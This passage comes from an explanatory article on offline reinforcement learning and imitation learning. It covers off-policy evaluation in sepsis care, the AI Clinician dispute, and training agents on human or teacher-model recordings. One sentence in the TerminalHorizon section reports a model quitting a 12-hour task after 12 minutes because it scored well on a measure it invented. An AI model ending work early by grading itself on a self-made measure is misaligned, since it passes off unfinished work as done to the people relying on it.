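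They traced much of the problem to the way the update computes each value estimate from the next one. A small error in the last value affects the one before it, and the errors accumulate over the horizon. To isolate this effect, they used a simulated combination lock with up to 4,096 positions, where each correct choice leads one position forward and a wrong one leads back to the start. The log covered all choices evenly, so distribution shift could not explain a failure. The standard update still produced large value errors, which grew with distance from the goal.

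Multi-step targets shorten the chain of estimates by using the actual rewards over n steps of the log:

target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ · V(state after n steps)

With n = 25, a 1,000-step task needs a chain of only 40 estimates. SHARSA, the method Park and colleagues introduced, also splits the policy in two. One part learns from the log to propose subgoals 25 or 50 steps ahead. SHARSA draws 32 proposals and picks the one with the highest learned value. The other part copies logged actions that lead to that subgoal.

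Even SHARSA did not master all the tasks, and its success with eight cubes fell from 36% at 100 million transitions to 21% at a billion. Multi-step targets also assume that the logged behaviour is good within each short segment. The team made the tests easier by giving the robot the exact positions of all objects and removing some goals that would have required it to handle unfamiliar situations. For each task, the team also tuned the penalty for departing from the logged behaviour, and the best strength ranged from 0.1 to 10. A shop owner without a simulator would have to choose that strength by estimating each policy's value from the old records, which the next section examines.

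Later methods shorten the chain further. *Transitive RL* (2025) learns the value of a long route by joining two routes of half the length, so 1,024 steps take ten rounds of joining. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) combines a similar approach with multi-step targets, and did better than versions of Transitive RL on three long tasks when the targets covered at least 25 steps. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) uses subgoals and blocks of k actions. Its error bound grows with √(T/k) instead of T, the number of steps, which for 1,000 steps in blocks of ten means 10 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) trains a model to predict the results of whole blocks of actions, and often outperformed earlier methods on long robot tasks with logs of about 100 million transitions.

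Few businesses have logs of that size. At ten decisions a day, the shop would take 274 years to record a million transitions. But errors accumulate with the number of decisions, not with their duration, so offline learning is better suited to slow tasks with few decisions, such as a farmer's choice of fertiliser each season, than to tasks with thousands of steps.

### Adding a little live practice

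Two mornings of live trading would have corrected the bread price, so one compromise is to train on the log first and then practise briefly in the real environment. Gazi and colleagues describe this as a repeating cycle for systems that work with people. The agent learns while in use, developers analyse the data between deployments, and an improved version starts the next round. They warn that the next group of patients may differ from the last, so old data can give the agent a misleading start.

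Live training can also make a policy worse before improving it. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), a simulated hopping robot trained by implicit Q-learning got much worse when live training began, but after a million steps it was better than at the start. Such a setback would be unacceptable in a hospital. The size of the problem depends on the method, and a conservative method designed for live fine-tuning improved the policy in more cases.

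*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a policy trained offline can perform arbitrarily badly in the real environment. Developers who have trained several candidates must therefore use some of their live trials to find the best one and the rest to improve it. The paper proposes a way to do both with the same limited set of trials.

*Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026) measured how much a policy can improve with a short period of practice on a real robot. The policy first copied 10 human demonstrations of each of four tasks, which gave success rates of 0% to 15%. Within 30 minutes of live training, it learned to plug in a charger and then succeeded every time. Its final success rates were 98% for picking up a banana, 70% for wiping a whiteboard and 60% for stacking blocks. The best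 competing methods reached 33.3% on wiping and 30% on stacking.

The robot started by copying rather than with offline reinforcement learning, so the result is better evidence for combining records with practice than for any particular offline method. The robot could also try plugging in a charger many times in half an hour, whereas a slow task would not allow many attempts in that time.

### Language-model agents and stored trajectories

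Language-model agents produce detailed records of their work, which developers can reuse without running the original environment. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPD*, cut stored trajectories into separate decisions and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on them:

1. The model, called the student, reads the recorded history up to one decision and writes eight possible responses. Nothing carries out the actions in them.
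2. A larger teacher model calculates how probable it finds each response. A response's score is the sum, over the words of its action, of log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).
3. Training makes responses that score above the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely. Simple rules also penalise repeated actions and wrong formats.

Comparing responses to the same history reduces one effect of distribution shift. If an unfamiliar history distorts all eight scores by the same amount, subtracting their average removes the distortion. Errors that affect only some of the responses remain.

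The table gives success rates on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop), and accuracy on questions that require searching, all in percent.

| Training of the student | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying stored trajectories | 90.6 | 51.6 | 37.0 |
| Live training, group-relative method | 72.8 | 56.8 | 37.7 |
| SAPD, teacher trained by copying | 96.6 | 59.4 | 38.8 |
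| SAPD, teacher trained by live reinforcement learning | 69.3 | 53.4 | 41.3 |

The more successful agent was sometimes the worse teacher. On WebShop, the teacher with live training had a success rate of 64.8%, against 59.7% for the other teacher, but its student did worse. Diao and colleagues suggest that its judgements of the stored histories were less useful because those histories were unlike the ones it would have produced itself.

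SAPD also preserved earlier skills. After learning shopping, household tasks and search in turn, the student succeeded on 50.8% of shopping tasks and 90.5% of household tasks with SAPD, compared with 2.3% and 7.8% with copying. Each training step was 4.7 to 12.4 times faster than in a comparable method that used the live environment, with the largest speedup on ALFWorld, where an episode can take 50 steps.

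A developer without a suitable teacher can try to train an agent on the trajectories alone. In *AgentBrew*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) let an agent explore an application and kept everything it did, including failures. Their method estimates how much each action contributed and gives useful actions more weight in training. It needs no program to check the results, and it can use good steps from trajectories that developers would normally discard.

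On slow tasks, such methods could save far more time than they do in these quick simulations. The record of one week-long project with 500 decisions would give SAPD 4,000 responses to compare, without another week of waiting. But SAPD compares the responses by the teacher's probabilities, not by what they would have led to. If the teacher also gives a higher probability to using whole euros in the accounting program, the student will learn to drop the cents.

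## Judging a policy from old records, with medicine as the test case

Offline training can produce several candidate policies, and someone has to decide which of them, if any, to use. The shop's owner could run each one for a quarter, but a hospital cannot try out a treatment policy just to see whether more patients die. Researchers instead estimate the policy's results from the records of doctors who followed their own judgement. Estimating how well one policy would do from data that another produced is called off-policy evaluation.

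### Three kinds of estimator

Importance weighting keeps the recorded outcomes but changes how much each one counts. The weight of a record is a product over all its decisions:

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / b(a₂ | s₂)] × …

Here π is the new policy and b is the behaviour policy. The estimate is the average of weight times return over all records. Suppose the shop's owner wants to know what bread would earn if it were always 10% off. The manager charged that price on 298 of 1,000 mornings, so each of those mornings gets a weight of 1/0.298, or about 3.36, and the others get zero. The 298 mornings earned €104 on average, so the estimate is also €104.

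The method is right on average with correct probabilities and enough records, but its estimates are erratic when few records match the policy. If the owner evaluated a policy of always charging half price, the two mornings before the street festival would each get a weight of 500, and the estimate would be €150 instead of the true €40. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This keeps the estimate within the range of recorded outcomes but introduces some bias.

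Another approach is to fit a model that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and action, then run the new policy inside it. This uses the whole log and gives steadier estimates. But any error in the model affects the estimate, and errors are most likely for actions that rarely appear in the log.

The doubly robust estimator starts with a model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, it averages

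Q̂(s, π) + w · (r − Q̂(s, a))

over the log, where Q̂(s, π) is the predicted reward under the new policy and Q̂(s, a) is the prediction for the logged action. If the model predicts €110 for bread at 10% off, the actual results fall €6 short on average, and the correction brings the estimate back to €104. Now suppose the model is right, but the owner thinks the manager charged that price 25% of the time. Importance weighting alone would give €124. The doubly robust estimate stays at €104, because the model's errors average zero and the wrong weights have nothing to distort. The estimator therefore works if either the model or the probabilities are right.

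### Why long episodes leave few usable records

Weights multiply over the decisions in an episode. Suppose an episode has 20 decisions, and at each one the new policy recommends a single action, which doctors take 80% of the time. A patient's record counts only if all 20 decisions match, which happens with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. Of 10,000 records, about 115 remain, each with a weight of 87. With 50 decisions, almost none match, and the hospital would need about 8 million records to have 115 left.

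| Agreement at each decision | Matching records of 10,000, 5 decisions | 20 decisions | 50 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3,277 | 115 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 5,905 | 1,216 | 52 |
| 95% | 7,738 | 3,585 | 769 |
| 99% | 9,510 | 8,179 | 6,050 |

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how few patient records can be used to judge a new policy. Using the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, they trained a policy to choose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. Of the 3,855 patients kept for testing, only 25 on average had received treatment that matched the policy throughout. At a mortality of 21%, a sample of 25 has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which is too large for researchers to distinguish a much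 better policy from a worse one.

The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients. Shorter stays were more likely to match because they included fewer decisions on which the policy and the doctors could differ. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

None of the estimators solved the problem. Importance weighting without dividing by the sum of the weights gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. The fitted model gave the policy a value of about 70, which would require stays less than half as long and no deaths. A doubly robust estimate favoured the policy over the doctors, but it included some of the model's overestimation. Weighted importance sampling alone showed no advantage for the policy.

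Larger databases help only partly. *Smart Imitator*, a later sepsis study, reports the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative as the weighted ones. It was 37,915 for the doctors' own policy but between 80 and 1,266 for the learned policies.

### Hidden reasons for treatment

Even millions of matching records can give the wrong answer if the doctors knew something that the log does not contain. Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, and sicker patients are also more likely to die. In the following invented example, treatment reduces mortality for everyone:

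| | Severely ill | Less ill | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 400 patients, 40% die | 100 patients, 5% die | 500 patients, 33% die |
| Untreated | 100 patients, 50% die | 400 patients, 10% die | 500 patients, 18% die |

If the log records severity, an analyst can compare similar patients and work out that mortality would be 22.5% if everyone were treated and 30% if nobody were. If it doesn't, the analyst sees only that 33% of treated patients died, compared with 18% of untreated patients. Treatment then appears to almost double the risk of death, and a policy trained on the log would learn to withhold it. With a hundred times as many patients, those two rates would stay the same, and the wrong conclusion would only look more certain.

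Statisticians call this hidden confounding. It violates the assumption that Rawat names sequential exchangeability, which requires that, among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment be unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. No calculation on the log can confirm this assumption, so Gottesman and colleagues advise asking clinicians whether the records contain everything that guides their decisions.

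Researchers can also lose information when they simplify the records. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and used these as the states. When they repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag could compare a policy's estimated value with its actual performance. They learned the policy from the records of simulated sepsis patients and estimated its value with weighted importance sampling and a fitted model. The estimates were optimistic, and the policy did poorly when they ran it in the simulator.

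### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) applied offline reinforcement learning to deciding how much fluid and vasopressor to give patients with sepsis, a decision on which medical practice varies widely. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels.

The training data came from 17,083 admissions to the intensive-care units of one teaching hospital. The team divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and used 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, to assign each step to one of 750 states. At each step the policy chose one of 25 actions, combining five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

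The team trained 500 versions of the policy on 80% of the admissions and used the rest to select the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit. They evaluated it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Weighted importance sampling gave the policy a value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Ignoring discounting, these values correspond to mortality of roughly 8% and 22%. On average, the policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

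Testing a policy on records from other hospitals guards against picking a version that did well by luck, but it does not remove confounding, because doctors there also give sicker patients more treatment.

The finding about matching doses is especially weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had already examined this kind of comparison with a similar policy. Mortality was lowest where the doses patients received matched the policy's and rose as the gap widened, but the same pattern appeared for a policy of random doses and for one that never treated anybody. Most doses are small, so a large gap usually means the patient received a very high dose, and those patients were sicker to begin with.

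They also found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. As in the half-price bread example, the algorithm chose an option that had almost no recorded failures because it had rarely been tried.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed to a warning sign in the original results, where a policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They also argued that importance weighting makes a policy look better when it departs from the doctors' choices in difficult cases. If such a patient dies, the death lowers the doctors' score but has almost no weight in the policy's score.

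They also objected to the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors within one step, so the summary of that step may show a patient with normal pressure who received the drug. In their re-creation of the system, the policy recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that their system was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready for use on patients. They argued that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model, one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so one odd recommendation was weak evidence about the original system. Komorowski and colleagues defended the 90-day reward because treatments that improve short-term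 measures such as blood pressure can worsen survival. They also argued that the score for giving no drugs was meaningless because it came only from the healthiest patients, and that their own policy could not have gained from the same bias because it gave more vasopressors than the doctors did.

The reply deals well with the re-creation but less well with the evaluation. A policy can give more drugs on average and still score well by disagreeing with doctors about the patients most likely to die. The developers also noted that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions matched the recommended action. But 5% agreement is low for a sequence of decisions, because only one record in 400 would match on two of them. Their model estimated mortality under the doctors' policy at 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%, but this did not test the new policy.

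Some of the developers have since raised a more basic problem with the reward. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026), they point out that sepsis is sometimes the natural end of a long illness. Counting every death in the records as a failed treatment can bias a model towards more aggressive care, even when comfort care would serve the patient better.

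### When to start vasopressin

A later study focused on a narrower decision, when to add a second drug for septic shock. Doctors usually treat this condition, in which sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure, with the vasopressor norepinephrine. They may then add vasopressin, but guidelines give little help with timing. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin.

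They trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 others. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood during shock.

| | Doctors | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from start of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
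| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Treatment that agreed with the policy was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The policy also had better estimated results under weighted importance sampling.

The study's own checks make the benefit look less certain. When the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and the interval included no effect. The association was also not statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. An unrecorded factor could explain the main result if it were associated with both agreement and survival by a ratio of about 1.46 each. Attentive care could plausibly be such a factor, because doctors who start vasopressin early may also give antibiotics early. The records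 did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, compare the result with earlier randomised trials, which together gave a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04) for vasopressin and similar drugs. Those trials were not designed to find the best time to start, so better timing could produce a larger benefit, but the gap is a reason for caution. They also criticise the reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, because the small rewards could add up over many hours and outweigh a death. The simple rules that the policy outperformed were also weak. One waited until the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7, although a threshold of 0.25 would have been closer to current guidelines.

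### What randomised trials have tested

Random assignment removes hidden confounding because a patient's condition cannot influence which treatment strategy the patient gets. The trial closest to the vasopressin question is VASSPR, which Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched every month between recommending that vasopressin be started at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 and recommending that it be started at 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days, and the planners expected about 2,050 patients to be enough to detect a 5.4-percentage-point difference.

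The trial began enrolling patients in February 2024, before the reinforcement learning study came out, and it tests fixed thresholds rather than the learned policy. A clear benefit from the lower threshold would support the policy's general advice to start vasopressin earlier, but not its choices for individual patients. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, a copy of the registry entry, says the main data collection is expected to end in July 2026. No results appear to be public yet.

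Another trial, ARISE FLUIDS, is relevant to the AI Clinician's preference for less fluid and more vasopressor. St Emlyn's' *To squeeze or not to squeeze* reports that the trial randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock to either restricted fluids with early vasopressors or more fluids with later vasopressors. A clinician's comment on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal notes that mortality was higher with early vasopressors, although the difference was not statistically significant. This result does not support using that strategy for everyone. A policy that selects the right patients for it could still work, but it would need its own trial.

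### Learning while a health app is in use

A badly timed message from a health app is much less dangerous than a wrong dose, so an agent can learn during deployment and avoid some of these problems. HeartSteps, which Gazi and colleagues use as a case study, decides several times a day whether to suggest a walk. Its developers had deployed it four times, first with inactive adults in the American Midwest, then twice with people who had high blood pressure and once with people who had obesity. They revised the system between deployments and were preparing a fifth.

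Each participant provides little data, so developers often pool results across people. Suppose the true effect of a suggestion varies between people with a standard deviation of 100 steps, and each observation of the effect has noise with a standard deviation of 1,000 steps. After 25 observations, the estimate for one person has a standard error of 200 steps. The best combination then gives that person's own data a weight of 20% and the group average 80%. After 400 observations, the person's own data gets 80%. With full pooling, the system would learn faster at first but would keep treating an unusual person like the average one.

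Developers also use simpler models and lower discount factors to make their estimates more stable. In a clinical trial, they usually have to fix the learning algorithm in advance, because changing it midway could invalidate the results.

An app that chooses messages partly at random can record the exact probability of each choice, so the importance weights are known and no hidden confounder can affect the choice of message. Long-term outcomes still have the horizon problem. If the app sends each suggestion with a probability of 50%, only about one record in a million matches a given sequence of 20 choices. Estimating a message's effect on the number of steps someone takes in the next half hour requires only one weight, but it doesn't show whether frequent messages eventually make people delete the app. If the app pools data across users, one person's results also influence the messages that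 others receive, which complicates the analysis.

Gazi and colleagues see promise in recent trials that test such learning systems as a whole on real participants. These trials provide stronger evidence than a score computed from old records.

### What a log can justify

Old records can justify replacing a whole policy only if they contain the reasons for past decisions, or the probabilities used for random ones, and if enough complete episodes match what the new policy would have done. An app with short-term outcomes might meet these conditions, but the sepsis records do not.

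A small change is easier to justify. Suppose a new policy leaves 19 of 20 decisions to the doctors and changes one, where doctors already take the new action 20% of the time. About 2,000 of 10,000 records then match, instead of 115. For this reason, Gottesman and colleagues recommend keeping learned policies close to what doctors already do. They also suggest offering doctors several reasonable actions instead of one, which lets more records count. If the reasons for the doctors' choices are well recorded and a mistake would do little harm, an estimate from 2,000 records may be enough to support introducing the change while monitoring the results.

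Starting vasopressin is also a single kind of decision, but a mistake could kill the patient, and the records omit important reasons for treatment. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses their policy at the bedside. Records can help researchers choose what such a trial should compare, especially where doctors already differ. VASSPR took 18 months to enrol enough patients to compare two fixed rules, so a hospital could test only a few of the many policies that an algorithm can produce from the same records.

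## Recorded human work as training data

The sepsis studies searched old records for better decisions than the doctors had made. A developer can instead train an agent to copy the decisions in the records, which is called behaviour cloning. This needs no reward and no trial runs by the agent, and many people's work can be recorded at the same time. If 1,000 shop managers each let a developer record one quarter of their work, the developer has 1,000 complete episodes after 91 days. Fifty successive reinforcement learning updates, each using new quarter-long episodes, would take about 12 years.

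A recording also contains far more information than an outcome does. Suppose the agent had a 50% chance of picking the manager's action at each decision. Each recorded decision then provides 1 bit, so a quarter with 910 decisions provides 910 bits, while learning whether the quarter met its profit target provides at most 1 bit. But an agent that copies individual decisions well may still do badly over a whole quarter.

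### How small errors grow

In behaviour cloning, the training program shows the model a recorded situation and raises the probability the model gives to what the person did next. This is ordinary supervised learning, which assumes that the situations the model meets later will resemble those in its training data. A copying agent breaks this assumption because its own actions affect what it sees next. If the manager never let the milk run out, an agent that forgets to order it once has no recorded example of what to do about an empty fridge, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

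*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total loss from such errors can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each good decision and makes one mistake per 10,000 decisions in familiar situations. Its first mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation, and it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Over 100 decisions it loses about 0.5 points on average. Over 1,000 decisions it loses about 48, because a first mistake is about ten times as likely and affects about ten times as many decisions. An agent that recovered immediately after each mistake would lose only 0.01 points over 100 decisions and 0.1 over 1,000.

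One remedy is to teach the agent how to recover from mistakes. In DAgger, a method from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), the agent acts and an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The program adds these answers to the training data and repeats the process. The paper tested the method on a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.*, where a new attempt takes minutes. In the shop, the manager would have to give answers for 910 decisions per quarter, and each round would take another 91 days. DAgger also helps less when mistakes are irreversible, because the manager can't tell the agent how to undo something like insulting a supplier.

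### A loss that avoids the growth

For years, the quadratic result suggested that plain copying was a poor choice for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the growth is avoidable under certain conditions. Their method minimises the logarithmic loss, which is the sum over all recorded decisions of

−log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to the person's action a in situation s. Language models already train with this loss. Minimising the sum selects the policy that is most likely to reproduce the complete recordings, whereas the older analysis counted mistakes at single steps.

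A simple example shows why whole recordings matter. Suppose a manager's work has been recorded for 40 quarters, and a candidate policy would depart from the manager's choices at some point in 10% of quarters. Its chance of matching all 40 is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so comparing it with the records will probably rule it out. This holds whether a quarter contains 10 decisions or 10,000. In the other 90% of quarters, the policy does what the manager would do and never reaches an unfamiliar situation, so on average it loses at most 10% of the total reward, even if its first departure always ruins the quarter.

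For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the bound is

expert's return − copy's return ≤ 8R · ln(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, N the number of candidate policies, n the number of recordings and δ the chance that the bound fails. With R = 1, a million candidates and δ = 5%, about 1,400 recordings guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, however long the task is. If R grows with the horizon, as it does when every decision can earn a point, the loss grows in proportion to the horizon but not with its square.

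The result depends on several assumptions:

- One of the candidate policies must match the expert exactly.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. If each step had its own separate rule, ln N would grow with the horizon.
- The expert must be consistent. If the expert's choices are partly random and every decision can earn a point, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the horizon.

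Foster and colleagues checked the prediction with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. They trained an expert by reinforcement learning and copied it at several horizons, with the total reward on the same scale each time. The copy's loss did not increase with the horizon.

Human experts are harder to imitate. Two managers may respond differently to the same shelves, and one manager may respond differently on different days. A recording can also omit what the person knew, so no policy that sees only the recording can match every choice. The theory shows that a task's length alone need not make imitation fail, but it does not guarantee that imitating office workers will succeed.

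*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that an imitating policy's errors can grow exponentially with the horizon when actions are continuous quantities, such as the force at a robot's joint. A deviation that grew by 5% at each step would be 132 times as large after 100 steps and about 17,000 times as large after 200. Offline reinforcement learning on the same data cannot avoid the problem by itself. More flexible policies can help, as can demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends such demonstrations and also lets the policy commit to several actions at a time. Typing and choosing from menus are less prone to this kind of error growth, because a language model picks each token from a fixed list.

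### What a recording contains

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a public system for recording computer work. The system runs in the background on a person's own machine and saves screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the operating system's description of the buttons and text on the screen. Paid annotators who had agreed to take part used it to record AgentNet, a set of 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, covering more than 140 applications and 190 websites.

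A raw recording may contain thousands of tiny events, so the software converts it into a shorter list of situations and actions:

1. It merges related events. A series of key presses becomes a piece of text, and a mouse movement followed by a click becomes one click.
2. It pairs each action with a picture of the screen from just before the action.
3. For clicks, it looks for a picture from before the mouse started to move. Otherwise the pointer would already be over the right button, and the model could learn to click wherever the pointer was.

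AgentNet's tasks average 18.6 steps. A quarter in the shop involves about 49 times as many decisions, so AgentNet provides little direct evidence about very long tasks. Most earlier collections had even shorter tasks, averaging about 5 to 15 steps.

Files and their edit histories can add what a screen recording misses, such as how a report changed between drafts. But neither shows why the person made a choice, which alternatives they considered or what a colleague told them in person. If the shop's manager avoids the cheapest supplier because a friend warned her about late deliveries, the recording shows only that she clicked on the second-cheapest offer.

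### Filling in the missing reasons

These gaps turned out to matter a great deal. When Wang and colleagues trained a model directly on about 27,000 sequences of screens and actions, it completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. They then had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write the thoughts that might have led to each action. It worked in three roles:

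- A reviewer compared the screen before and after each action and flagged mistakes and unnecessary steps.
- A writer used the goal, the earlier steps and the recorded action to produce a plausible line of reasoning. A red marker and an enlarged image showed it where the person had clicked.
- A summariser rewrote vague task descriptions and scored the whole recording.

The training program did not teach the model to repeat the flagged steps, but it kept them in the history so that the next thoughts could describe the mistake and plan a correction. The team had not asked annotators for perfect demonstrations, because recordings of people making and fixing mistakes include situations that flawless recordings lack.

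With the added thoughts and other changes to the training, a model trained on about 27,000 recordings completed 18.5% of the tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that larger models completed, with a limit of 100 steps per task.

| Model | Additional training on computer tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | None | 3.9 |
| OpenCUA-32B | Human recordings with inferred thoughts | 34.8 |
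| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None | 5.0 |
| OpenCUA-72B | More human recordings, plus 8,000 trajectories from an agent using OpenAI's o3 | 45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of 2025 | Not public | 61.4 |

The 32-billion-parameter model is better evidence for the value of human recordings, because the larger one was also trained to imitate another AI system. People supplied the actions in the smaller model's training data, while Claude wrote the thoughts and the team added general text and image data. The smaller model gained about 31 points without any reinforcement learning of its own.

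More recordings helped, even when they came from a different operating system, but the models remained fragile. One of the smaller ones succeeded on 20% of tasks in a single attempt but on 39% in at least one of 16 attempts, even though it always picked its most probable action and the starting conditions were almost identical. A different system date alone could change the outcome. Raising the step limit from 50 to 100 added only 0.7 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. Most tasks needed fewer than 50 steps, and the team found that models often failed to notice their mistakes and wasted extra steps in repetitive loops.

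Inferred thoughts can also be wrong, because the writer already knows the action and produces a reason that fits it, which may not have been the person's. For the manager's choice of supplier, it might write that the second-cheapest offer had better packaging. The agent would then learn to pay extra for packaging. Developers can instead ask workers to explain their decisions as they go. This captures some of the missing conversations, but it takes time, and people do not always know why they made a choice.

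General models are also being trained on recordings of physical work. According to Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first publicly released model of its kind to learn from both first-person recordings of people and recordings of people steering robots. It can control robots on basic tasks without further training. This suggests that the method works at a large scale, but it does not show how much the recordings contributed compared with the rest of the model's training.

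### Copying a stronger model instead

Much of what developers call demonstration data comes entirely from a stronger model, the teacher, rather than from people. The teacher attempts the tasks, and a weaker model is trained to copy its trajectories. The training method is the same as with human demonstrations. A teacher works faster than a person, can write down its reasoning and can be recorded without objection, but it must already be able to do the task. Copying a teacher produced most of the gain in the *KLong* paper-replication experiment.

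Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, used this approach for long command-line tasks. Their system, TerminalHorizon, builds the tasks automatically:

1. An agent studies documentation, code and reports of real problems in a professional field, then proposes a task.
2. Another agent builds the computer environment, a solution and a hidden test.
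3. An independent agent attempts the task without seeing the solution or the test.
4. A review looks for work that the builder did by accident. For example, if the environment already contains the function that the agent was supposed to write, the system removes it and tries again.
5. Once a task works, the system adds requirements that build on the earlier results.

This produced 1,535 environments. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each task twice, and 2,852 trajectories remained after filtering. They averaged 52.8 turns, compared with about 4 to 16 for nine other collections of such tasks. Zou and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to copy the trajectories, without reinforcement learning. The table gives scores in percent.

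| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 46.8 | 60.7 |
| AutomationBench (business automation) | 5.5 | 17.2 |
| VitaBench (everyday services) | 20.5 | 31.8 |
| τ²-bench, airline (customer service) | 79.0 | 84.5 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 86.7 | 93.3 |

The gains outside the command line suggest that the model learned habits useful in many kinds of work. In one 12-hour research task on combining three-dimensional scans from several viewpoints, the original model stopped after 12 minutes because it had scored well on a measure it had made up. The trained model checked its work by leaving out one viewpoint at a time, found missing surfaces and kept improving. Its final score was 27% higher. The team chose this single example to illustrate the method, but it supports the idea that persistence and checking take relatively little data to learn.

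The effect of trajectory length is less clear. On an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, the model scored 55.8%, compared with 52.8% for a model from *Terminal-Universe* (2026) that started from the same base and was trained to imitate more than ten times as many trajectories. But the two projects used different teachers and tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

Imitating more of each trajectory can lower performance. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, a model trained on the first 12,000 tokens of each trajectory solved more tasks than one trained on the first 16,000. A selective method raised the number of successful attempts to 126, from 110 with training on all of the 16,000-token data. It trained the model on short openings first, then added only the continuations that were already fairly probable under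 the model. With half of the long data, it still reached 122 successful attempts.

Old trajectories may be more useful as a source of tasks than as examples to copy. *Terminal-Universe* rebuilt 37,300 working environments from public records of AI agents, had a strong teacher model solve new tasks in them, and kept only the solutions that passed a check. Training on these solutions worked far better than training on the original records. Recordings of human work might be used the same way if they include the files and software needed to rebuild the task. For a task such as running a shop for a month, the developer would also have to simulate the customers.

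### Who supplies the recordings

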